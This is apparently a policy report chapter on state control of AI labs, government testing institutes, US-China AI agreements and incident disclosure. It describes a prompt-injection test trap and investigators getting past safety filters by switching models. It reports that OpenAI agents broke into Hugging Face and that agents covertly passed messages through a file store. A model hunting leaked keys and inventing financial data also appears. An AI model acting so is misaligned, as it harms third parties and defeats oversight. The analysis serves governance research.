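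The governments can do some things that the labs can't, such as promise restraint in war or assure each other that an intrusion was an accident. They could also reach Chinese developers, none of which belongs to the Forum. They are least likely to share information about distillation, because the American labs collect it to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models.

The official channel also connects government officials rather than laboratory staff. If state control stopped OpenAI from warning Anthropic about a jailbreak, talks between the US and China would not restore that contact. The US government would have to arrange it domestically.

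## Government AI institutes and joint testing

Nine countries and the European Union have bodies that test AI models, and since 2024 these AI institutes have compared their methods. They could do some of what the labs now do for each other, particularly testing. But an institute usually gets access to an unreleased model only because the developer allows it. In 2026 the US government interfered with that access even though it owned none of the developers.

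### Ten members and a new name

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the institutes as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks.

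Governments have since moved away from the word "safety" in naming these bodies. Britain's institute replaced it with "security" in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to competitiveness and foreign threats. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected changing priorities. The network's work probably changed less than its name, because its joint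 tests had always been about how to measure models.

The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The members plan to work on AI agents next. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the members had published three joint tests as of November 2026, the latest in July 2025.

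### Three joint tests

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's freely downloadable model. They chose public tests that models had largely mastered, to compare testing procedures. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the model scored 96.4% on school maths problems in the American test and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in the limits on answer length and in how the software extracted the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

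On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 for the Americans, 77.5 for the Singaporeans and 73.3 for the British, mainly because the Americans had asked it to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions. None of these scores is wrong, and nobody could correct the gap. If two governments had agreed to ban any model that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill, a gap this large could lead one government to ban a model that the other allowed.

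In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes asked two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, about crime, privacy and other risks in ten languages. An automatic grader gave broadly similar results across languages, but native speakers who checked its grading found errors, especially in Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. They agreed on the prompts beforehand, which avoided much of the reconciling they had done in 2024. Companies can use this work too, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the exercise in explaining why safeguards may weaken outside English.

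The third exercise tested AI agents in nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so nothing they did had real effects (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

The agents passed only about 40% of the English tasks, whereas the best scores on the conversational tasks in an earlier exercise had reached about 99%. Refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure, so failing a task did not necessarily mean that an agent had behaved dangerously. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two models used as automatic judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and they were too lenient in most languages. In a separate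 set of hacking tasks, faults in the simulated computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the agents could do.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise. The other members had unequal roles. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while there is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but other institutes ran and scored them. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya and Canada may have preferred this division of work. Still, membership of the network doesn't show that a government could check a frontier model by itself.

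The exercises also avoided the hardest political problem, which is that a developer or government may have to answer for a bad result. The first two used models that anyone could download, and the third kept its models anonymous.

### Access by consent

The institutes arrange tests of unreleased models separately. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release (Feiner, in *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*). Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the results. In 2025 both companies also voluntarily let both institutes examine their safeguards (Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*).

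That work went deeper than the companies' tests of each other that summer, which had mostly confirmed known problems. CyberScoop reports that government testers found a jailbreak so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards rather than patch them. Anthropic said that governments bring expertise in intelligence and cybersecurity, and that testers with deeper access can find more sophisticated flaws. A company can also share this access more comfortably with an institute than with a competitor, because the institute doesn't sell models.

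Outside testers will need more access as models improve but have no general right to it, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump asked American labs to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that lobbyists reportedly got the period cut from 90 days. The order is voluntary and explicitly avoids a licensing system, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

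Some observers doubt that this testing is voluntary in practice. HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026) points to the threat of export controls behind it, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June controls on Anthropic turned voluntary review into required oversight. Passing the tests apparently didn't protect Anthropic from the department that ran them. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites people close to the matter who said that Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days before the department froze it.

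An institute can test any model it can download without anyone's consent. In 2025 CAISI ran DeepSeek's open models on its own computers and published a critical evaluation of them. Western institutes could no longer test new Chinese models this way if Beijing stopped its labs from releasing them openly.

### Britain loses access and regains it

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026, without first giving it to Britain's institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls this a first for a major model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that similar American bodies did get access.

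Later that month it emerged that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request is why Britain didn't get Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, but Anthropic has given no explanation.

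The administration reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. American developers may again give Britain early access, according to a Telegraph report summarized by Reuters (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Narayan was confident that the institute could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

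The US government had only made a request, and the companies could in principle have refused. If it owned the labs, it could tell their staff not to send the models.

The US government would still have reasons to give some foreign testers access. The British institute is the best-funded of its kind and might find flaws that American testers had missed, as a British reviewer did at Sandia. The European Union could also bar a state-owned lab from selling a model in Europe until the EU's AI Office had tested it. These arguments would be weaker for a classified model that the lab did not sell. Britain might get access through its intelligence alliance with the United States, but Kenya has none, so the network could split between members with clearances and members without.

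### Who would publish a bad result?

An institute would face a different problem if its own government owned the lab. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides their resources. The evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and continue them over time. Under state ownership, the same government would be both the developer and the provider of the institute's resources.

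CAISI would start from a weak position. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary changed CAISI's name and mission with a single announcement. His department also holds the government's shares in Intel. If it held shares in OpenAI too, it would lose money if its own tests of OpenAI's models had bad results.

A minority stake would create this conflict of interest but leave the company free to invite other testers. A law requiring private labs to accept tests could improve on the present system, because CAISI would no longer need their consent. If the law also gave CAISI the right to publish its findings, neither the lab nor the Commerce Secretary could suppress a critical report.

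Under a classified contract, CAISI might not do the testing. Its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, although it works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Both have cleared staff who could test a secret model, but they would also be among its users, and the public would not see their results.

Independent testing could continue even if the state fully owned the laboratories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can regulate the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority because Congress made the commission a separate agency with its own legal powers. An AI institute would need similar protection, including the power to delay a release and a duty to report to Congress when it couldn't publish its findings.

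A foreign institute could criticise a state-owned lab more freely, because its staff would answer to another government. But it would depend on the lab's owner for access to the next model, so its evaluators may avoid findings that could lead the owner to deny them access. Adan and colleagues describe this pressure among researchers who rely on AI companies.

### China's counterpart

China was not a founding member of the network. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes as a bid to be included in international discussions on AI. China was still not a member of the network in 2026.

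CnAISDA is a coalition of eight universities and research bodies, centred on Tsinghua. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models itself. Some members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, though the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear. The coalition's exact relationship with the government is also unclear, although its leaders credibly claim official support.

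CnAISDA says it wants to work with institutes in other countries. In July 2026 it held a closed meeting in Shanghai on testing and on how countries might recognise each other's safety standards. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports more than 70 participants, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. There is no public record of a joint test between CnAISDA and the network. They could run one on an open model, as the network did in 2024, without either side revealing a secret system.

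### Which industry tasks the institutes perform

Government AI institutes already do much of the same testing that OpenAI and Anthropic did on each other's models in 2025, sometimes with better access. But they work alone or in pairs, under agreements with particular companies. The network of institutes as a whole has compared testing methods, mostly on open models.

The institutes are much further from replacing the Frontier Model Forum. An institute that finds a jailbreak can tell the developer, but no institute has announced a regular way to warn the developer's competitors. The network's members are also wary of circulating such details. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about testing methods but would withhold jailbreak techniques and dangerous test data.

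CAISI could collect warnings from the American labs and pass them on, since it already has agreements with several. The companies might hesitate to use it, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also imposes export controls. After the government acted on Amazon's finding about Fable 5, a company could reasonably worry about how the government would use a warning it sent to CAISI.

The institutes also can't keep the companies' promises for them. A tester can report that a model has crossed a threshold, but under the June order the company still decides whether to release it. The unofficial scientific dialogues are still better than the network for contact with Chinese researchers, because they have had Chinese participants since their first meeting.

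## Would state control make agreement between governments easier?

A government that controlled its frontier labs could carry out an agreement with another government more easily, but the other government might trust the agreement less. Much of the gain would come from being able to give the labs orders, which a government can also do by law without owning them. The loss of trust would come mainly from secrecy and military use.

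### The case that it would help

A government that signs a treaty has to make its companies obey it. If President Trump agreed with President Xi to stop training models above a certain size, he would have to persuade or compel several American companies, and any of them might go to court, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. If the state owned the laboratories, the government could order their directors to stop. It could also let foreign inspectors into its data centres without asking shareholders.

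A single national project would have no domestic competitors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how to make such a project safer, without arguing for or against creating one. It points out that the project could apply one set of thresholds for pausing, whereas a company that pauses today may fall behind a less careful one. In February 2026, Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

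Under her plan, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally. The project's staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that each major step was safe. If a serious danger forced a long pause, the government would tell China, ideally with evidence China could check, and start work on a non-proliferation treaty. A private lab could also tell China that it had paused, but it couldn't negotiate a treaty.

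Some company leaders want governments to do more. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested that the United States use its lead to build a global AI safety body that might include China, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* His model was the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Amodei has called for slower development and for government power to block training runs.

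Neither man was asking the government to buy his company. IAEA inspectors already visit privately owned reactors in Japan, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit private chemical plants. An international AI agency could inspect private labs too, if governments passed laws to let it in.

### The case that it would not

Other countries may see a state AI laboratory as a weapons programme. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses seven properties to rank three ways of building advanced AI: private companies, a national project, and a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies.

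| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoids a harmful race | Allied | Private | National |
| Keeps the peace | Allied | Private | National |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Likely to be achievable | Private | National | Allied |

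Belfield ranks the national project last, behind the private companies, on avoiding a race and keeping the peace, the two properties that matter most for diplomacy. The rankings are his own judgement, and he says researchers in the field disagree on these questions.

He reasons that other states would fear that a national project's owner might use advanced AI to undermine their security or their governments. A state that couldn't win the race would have to accept American dominance, negotiate, or try to coerce the United States, for example with cyberattacks, blockades or threats of military strikes. Fear of a national project could therefore lead a rival to negotiate an agreement, but it could also start a war. Even Hastings-Woodhouse, whose aim is to make a national project safer, wants it to prepare for threats of attack from a nuclear-armed country.

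Secrecy would make such fears harder to correct. Belfield says it contributed to several Cold War panics, such as the "missile gap", when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Hastings-Woodhouse says several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. She wants a separate body to track China's progress, because the people building the American system might exaggerate it to justify going faster.

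The United States and China may already be misreading each other. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security. American analysts often assume that Beijing has effectively nationalised its labs. If China already regards OpenAI as an arm of the American state, it would have less reason to be alarmed by a formal takeover, which slightly weakens the argument against one. But a formal takeover would make it much harder for the Americans to deny that OpenAI is an arm of the state.

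Technical exchanges would also depend more on the general relationship between the two governments. The US and Russian governments stopped meetings between their weapons laboratories after the Ukraine crisis of 2014. But the nuclear operators' association, which no government runs, kept reviewing Russian plants after the full-scale invasion of 2022.

### Would an allied project be easier to trust?

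Belfield prefers the allied partnership partly because it would be harder to hide. The United States would have to tell its partners when it planned to train a large model, for how long and with how much computing power. It could then share some of this information with China, along with edited versions of its risk assessments. China would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because the United States would struggle to secretly persuade several governments and companies to support one. Belfield thinks the partnership might eventually become the main place for inspections like those that verified nuclear arms treaties.

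However, China would not be a member. Belfield thinks the risk of espionage rules that out, and he expects China to criticise the project. The US government would probably make the final decisions, while its allies could object or leave. Beijing might see those allies more as additional opponents than as a safeguard.

The partnership also ranks last for feasibility, and events in 2026 support that ranking. For part of the year, the Trump administration kept new American models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which only wanted to test them. Belfield thinks full nationalisation is very unlikely too, because buying the companies could cost trillions of dollars, seizing them would bring lawsuits, and the US government has little recent experience running such projects.

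### What the disagreement depends on

The two sides disagree partly about how much control ownership gives a government beyond what it already has through law. The export directive of June 2026 took two Anthropic models off the market, although the government owned no part of the company. China has less need to seize its labs because, as The Cairo Review explains, it can already steer them through model registration, government purchases and access to computing power. Belfield describes laws under which a company would notify its government before a large training run, report its big data centres, and eventually wait for permission to train or release a model. Such laws would let a government keep most promises about private labs, and ownership would mainly add speed and some protection against lawsuits.

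A bigger problem is checking whether governments keep their promises. An inspector at a nuclear plant can measure how far its uranium has been enriched, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an inspector at an AI data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. She suggests developing chips that block forbidden work, and cites a proposal whose backers think a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concerted effort. She would keep this research outside the secret part of the national project, perhaps at Sandia, so that more people could work on it and other countries could join.

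If such chips worked, China could verify American promises whether companies or the government owned the labs. Without the chips, it would have to rely on weaker evidence. Companies reveal some of this evidence because they have customers, investors, and employees who change jobs. Belfield thinks a national project could more easily conceal that it had begun training a frontier model. State ownership would therefore damage trust most while the verification technology is still immature.

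They also disagree about which race matters. Merging the American labs would end the race between OpenAI and Anthropic but not the one with China, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a national project would probably aim to reach human-level AI before America's adversaries do. A merger would remove a real obstacle to pausing if companies keep going mainly because they fear domestic competitors, but not if they mainly fear China. In that case, the people who fear China most would be in charge. Anthropic's revised policy is weak evidence that domestic competition is the main obstacle, since it makes a pause depend partly on what competitors do, but it doesn't show which competitors worry the company most.

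### How an agreement would end

Governments might be more willing to limit AI if they knew when the limits would be lifted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power used to train a model. Finke pessimistically assumes that no signatory could switch off another's chips, so countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

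Earlier treaties offer little guidance on lifting the cap. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that had conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most only explain how one country can leave. He recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when developers could safely go further. Under his proposal, a country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

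Finke expects private developers to work hard to satisfy any condition for raising the cap, whether or not the danger has passed, because they would profit from a higher cap. A state takeover would remove the shareholders' interest, but the state would have its own reasons to want the cap raised, such as military advantage. The same government would also decide whether to stay in the agreement, so it would have to restrain itself, whereas at present it can restrain a company that wants to go faster.

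Secrecy would also complicate one of the conditions Finke discusses, the approval of an expert council. Scientists would need to see the latest safety research before they could say that training larger models had become safe. Unless governments shared or declassified that research, the council would have to rely on whatever the state laboratories chose to show it.

### How word of the Hugging Face breach spread

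OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. How the news spread shows who learns of a private lab's AI accident, and how quickly.

The agents were hacking between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), although some accounts give a shorter period starting on July 11. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. On July 16 it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose model was responsible.

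An American lab's agents had attacked the company. Its investigators first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked their requests. They then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to help work out what had happened.

OpenAI still didn't know it was involved. On July 17, according to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found some of Hugging Face's credentials among the files OpenAI's agents had left behind, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face recognised the credentials, and had come across OpenAI's name in its own investigation.

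OpenAI told the public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". OpenAI shut down work involving the unreleased models by July 23, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model at issue.

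Other labs apparently learned of OpenAI's role from its public post. There is no public record of an earlier private warning to them, though OpenAI could have sent one through the Frontier Model Forum. It did privately tell JFrog, a software supplier, about flaws the agents had found in JFrog's product. By July 29, Hugging Face had published a 23-page analysis and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was under heavy pressure from security researchers and the rest of the industry to share more. OpenAI published its technical report in August and arranged for METR and Redwood Research to review the models' behaviour independently.

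### What governments heard

American law arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined laws in California, New York and Illinois that share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injuries or very large financial losses. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the incident also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California officials later said the breach didn't meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

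The EU's AI Act was also a poor fit. It requires reports of serious harm to property, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that for AI systems this seems to mean physical objects, and the agents hadn't damaged any. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, though GovAI doesn't say when. The US and China hadn't yet agreed on their incident channel, so Chinese officials probably learned of the breach from the news.

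### Reviews and further disclosures

After reviewing millions of records of its models' past training and tests, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on September 16, the earliest from the previous October. In one, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used an internal file store as a message board. In another, a model searched for other people's exposed access keys and, when it still couldn't find the financial data it was looking for, made the data up. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that OpenAI also promised to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases would take longer.

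Anthropic's agents had also attacked real targets that summer, but no rule required labs to search their records after the Hugging Face breach or to tell each other what they found. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses, independent investigations of serious cases, and a way to make sure other developers learn the lessons.

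### The same breach by a state laboratory

Suppose OpenAI had been part of the US Department of Energy in July 2026 and its unreleased models had been classified. What follows is inference, and some of it is more certain than the rest.

Hugging Face would almost certainly still have made its July 16 announcement, because it was a private company that had found the intrusion on its own. It would probably still have gone to law enforcement, which would have been part of the same government as the attacker. Investigators with the right clearances might have identified the source sooner, but their superiors might also have told them not to pursue the matter.

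It is uncertain whether state ownership would have prevented the breach. Belfield expects a national project to have the best security, but he mainly means protection against theft by outsiders, and OpenAI's agents were already inside.

With an emergency message system, the President might have learned of the laboratory's role by the evening of July 20. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to have a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to send the President urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

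OpenAI confirmed the connection by comparing credentials with Hugging Face on the day it found them. Hugging Face might have waited much longer if the laboratory had been classified, because staff would have needed permission to tell an outside company what their agents had taken, or even that the agents existed. An official who understood the danger could have given permission within hours, but another might have waited for lawyers.

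The public admission of July 21 is the step a state laboratory would have been most likely to delay or drop, because it would have meant admitting that the United States had broken into a company's computers. Hugging Face is American, so the government might have settled the matter quietly. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the intrusion would have counted as an act of the US government, and Beijing would have had much less reason than Delangue to believe it was an accident.

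Other state-run labs could have done better than the private ones did, because the President could have ordered them all to stop similar tests and search their records the same day. A private lab outside the project would have heard nothing unless someone declassified a warning. The public would also have understood less. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the most useful questions about the breach came from outside the government, including from employees of OpenAI's competitors.

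If OpenAI had been a classified laboratory, the greatest loss would probably have been the six later disclosures. Outsiders were unlikely to notice most of those incidents, so the laboratory could have kept them secret. Other countries might want to hear about such cases. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes an alert for near misses that reveal a poorly controlled risk to other developers or countries, even if nobody was harmed. Chinese officials preparing to discuss runaway agents with the Americans that autumn could read about seven incidents at OpenAI. With a classified laboratory, they might have known of only one, and perhaps not whose agents had caused it.
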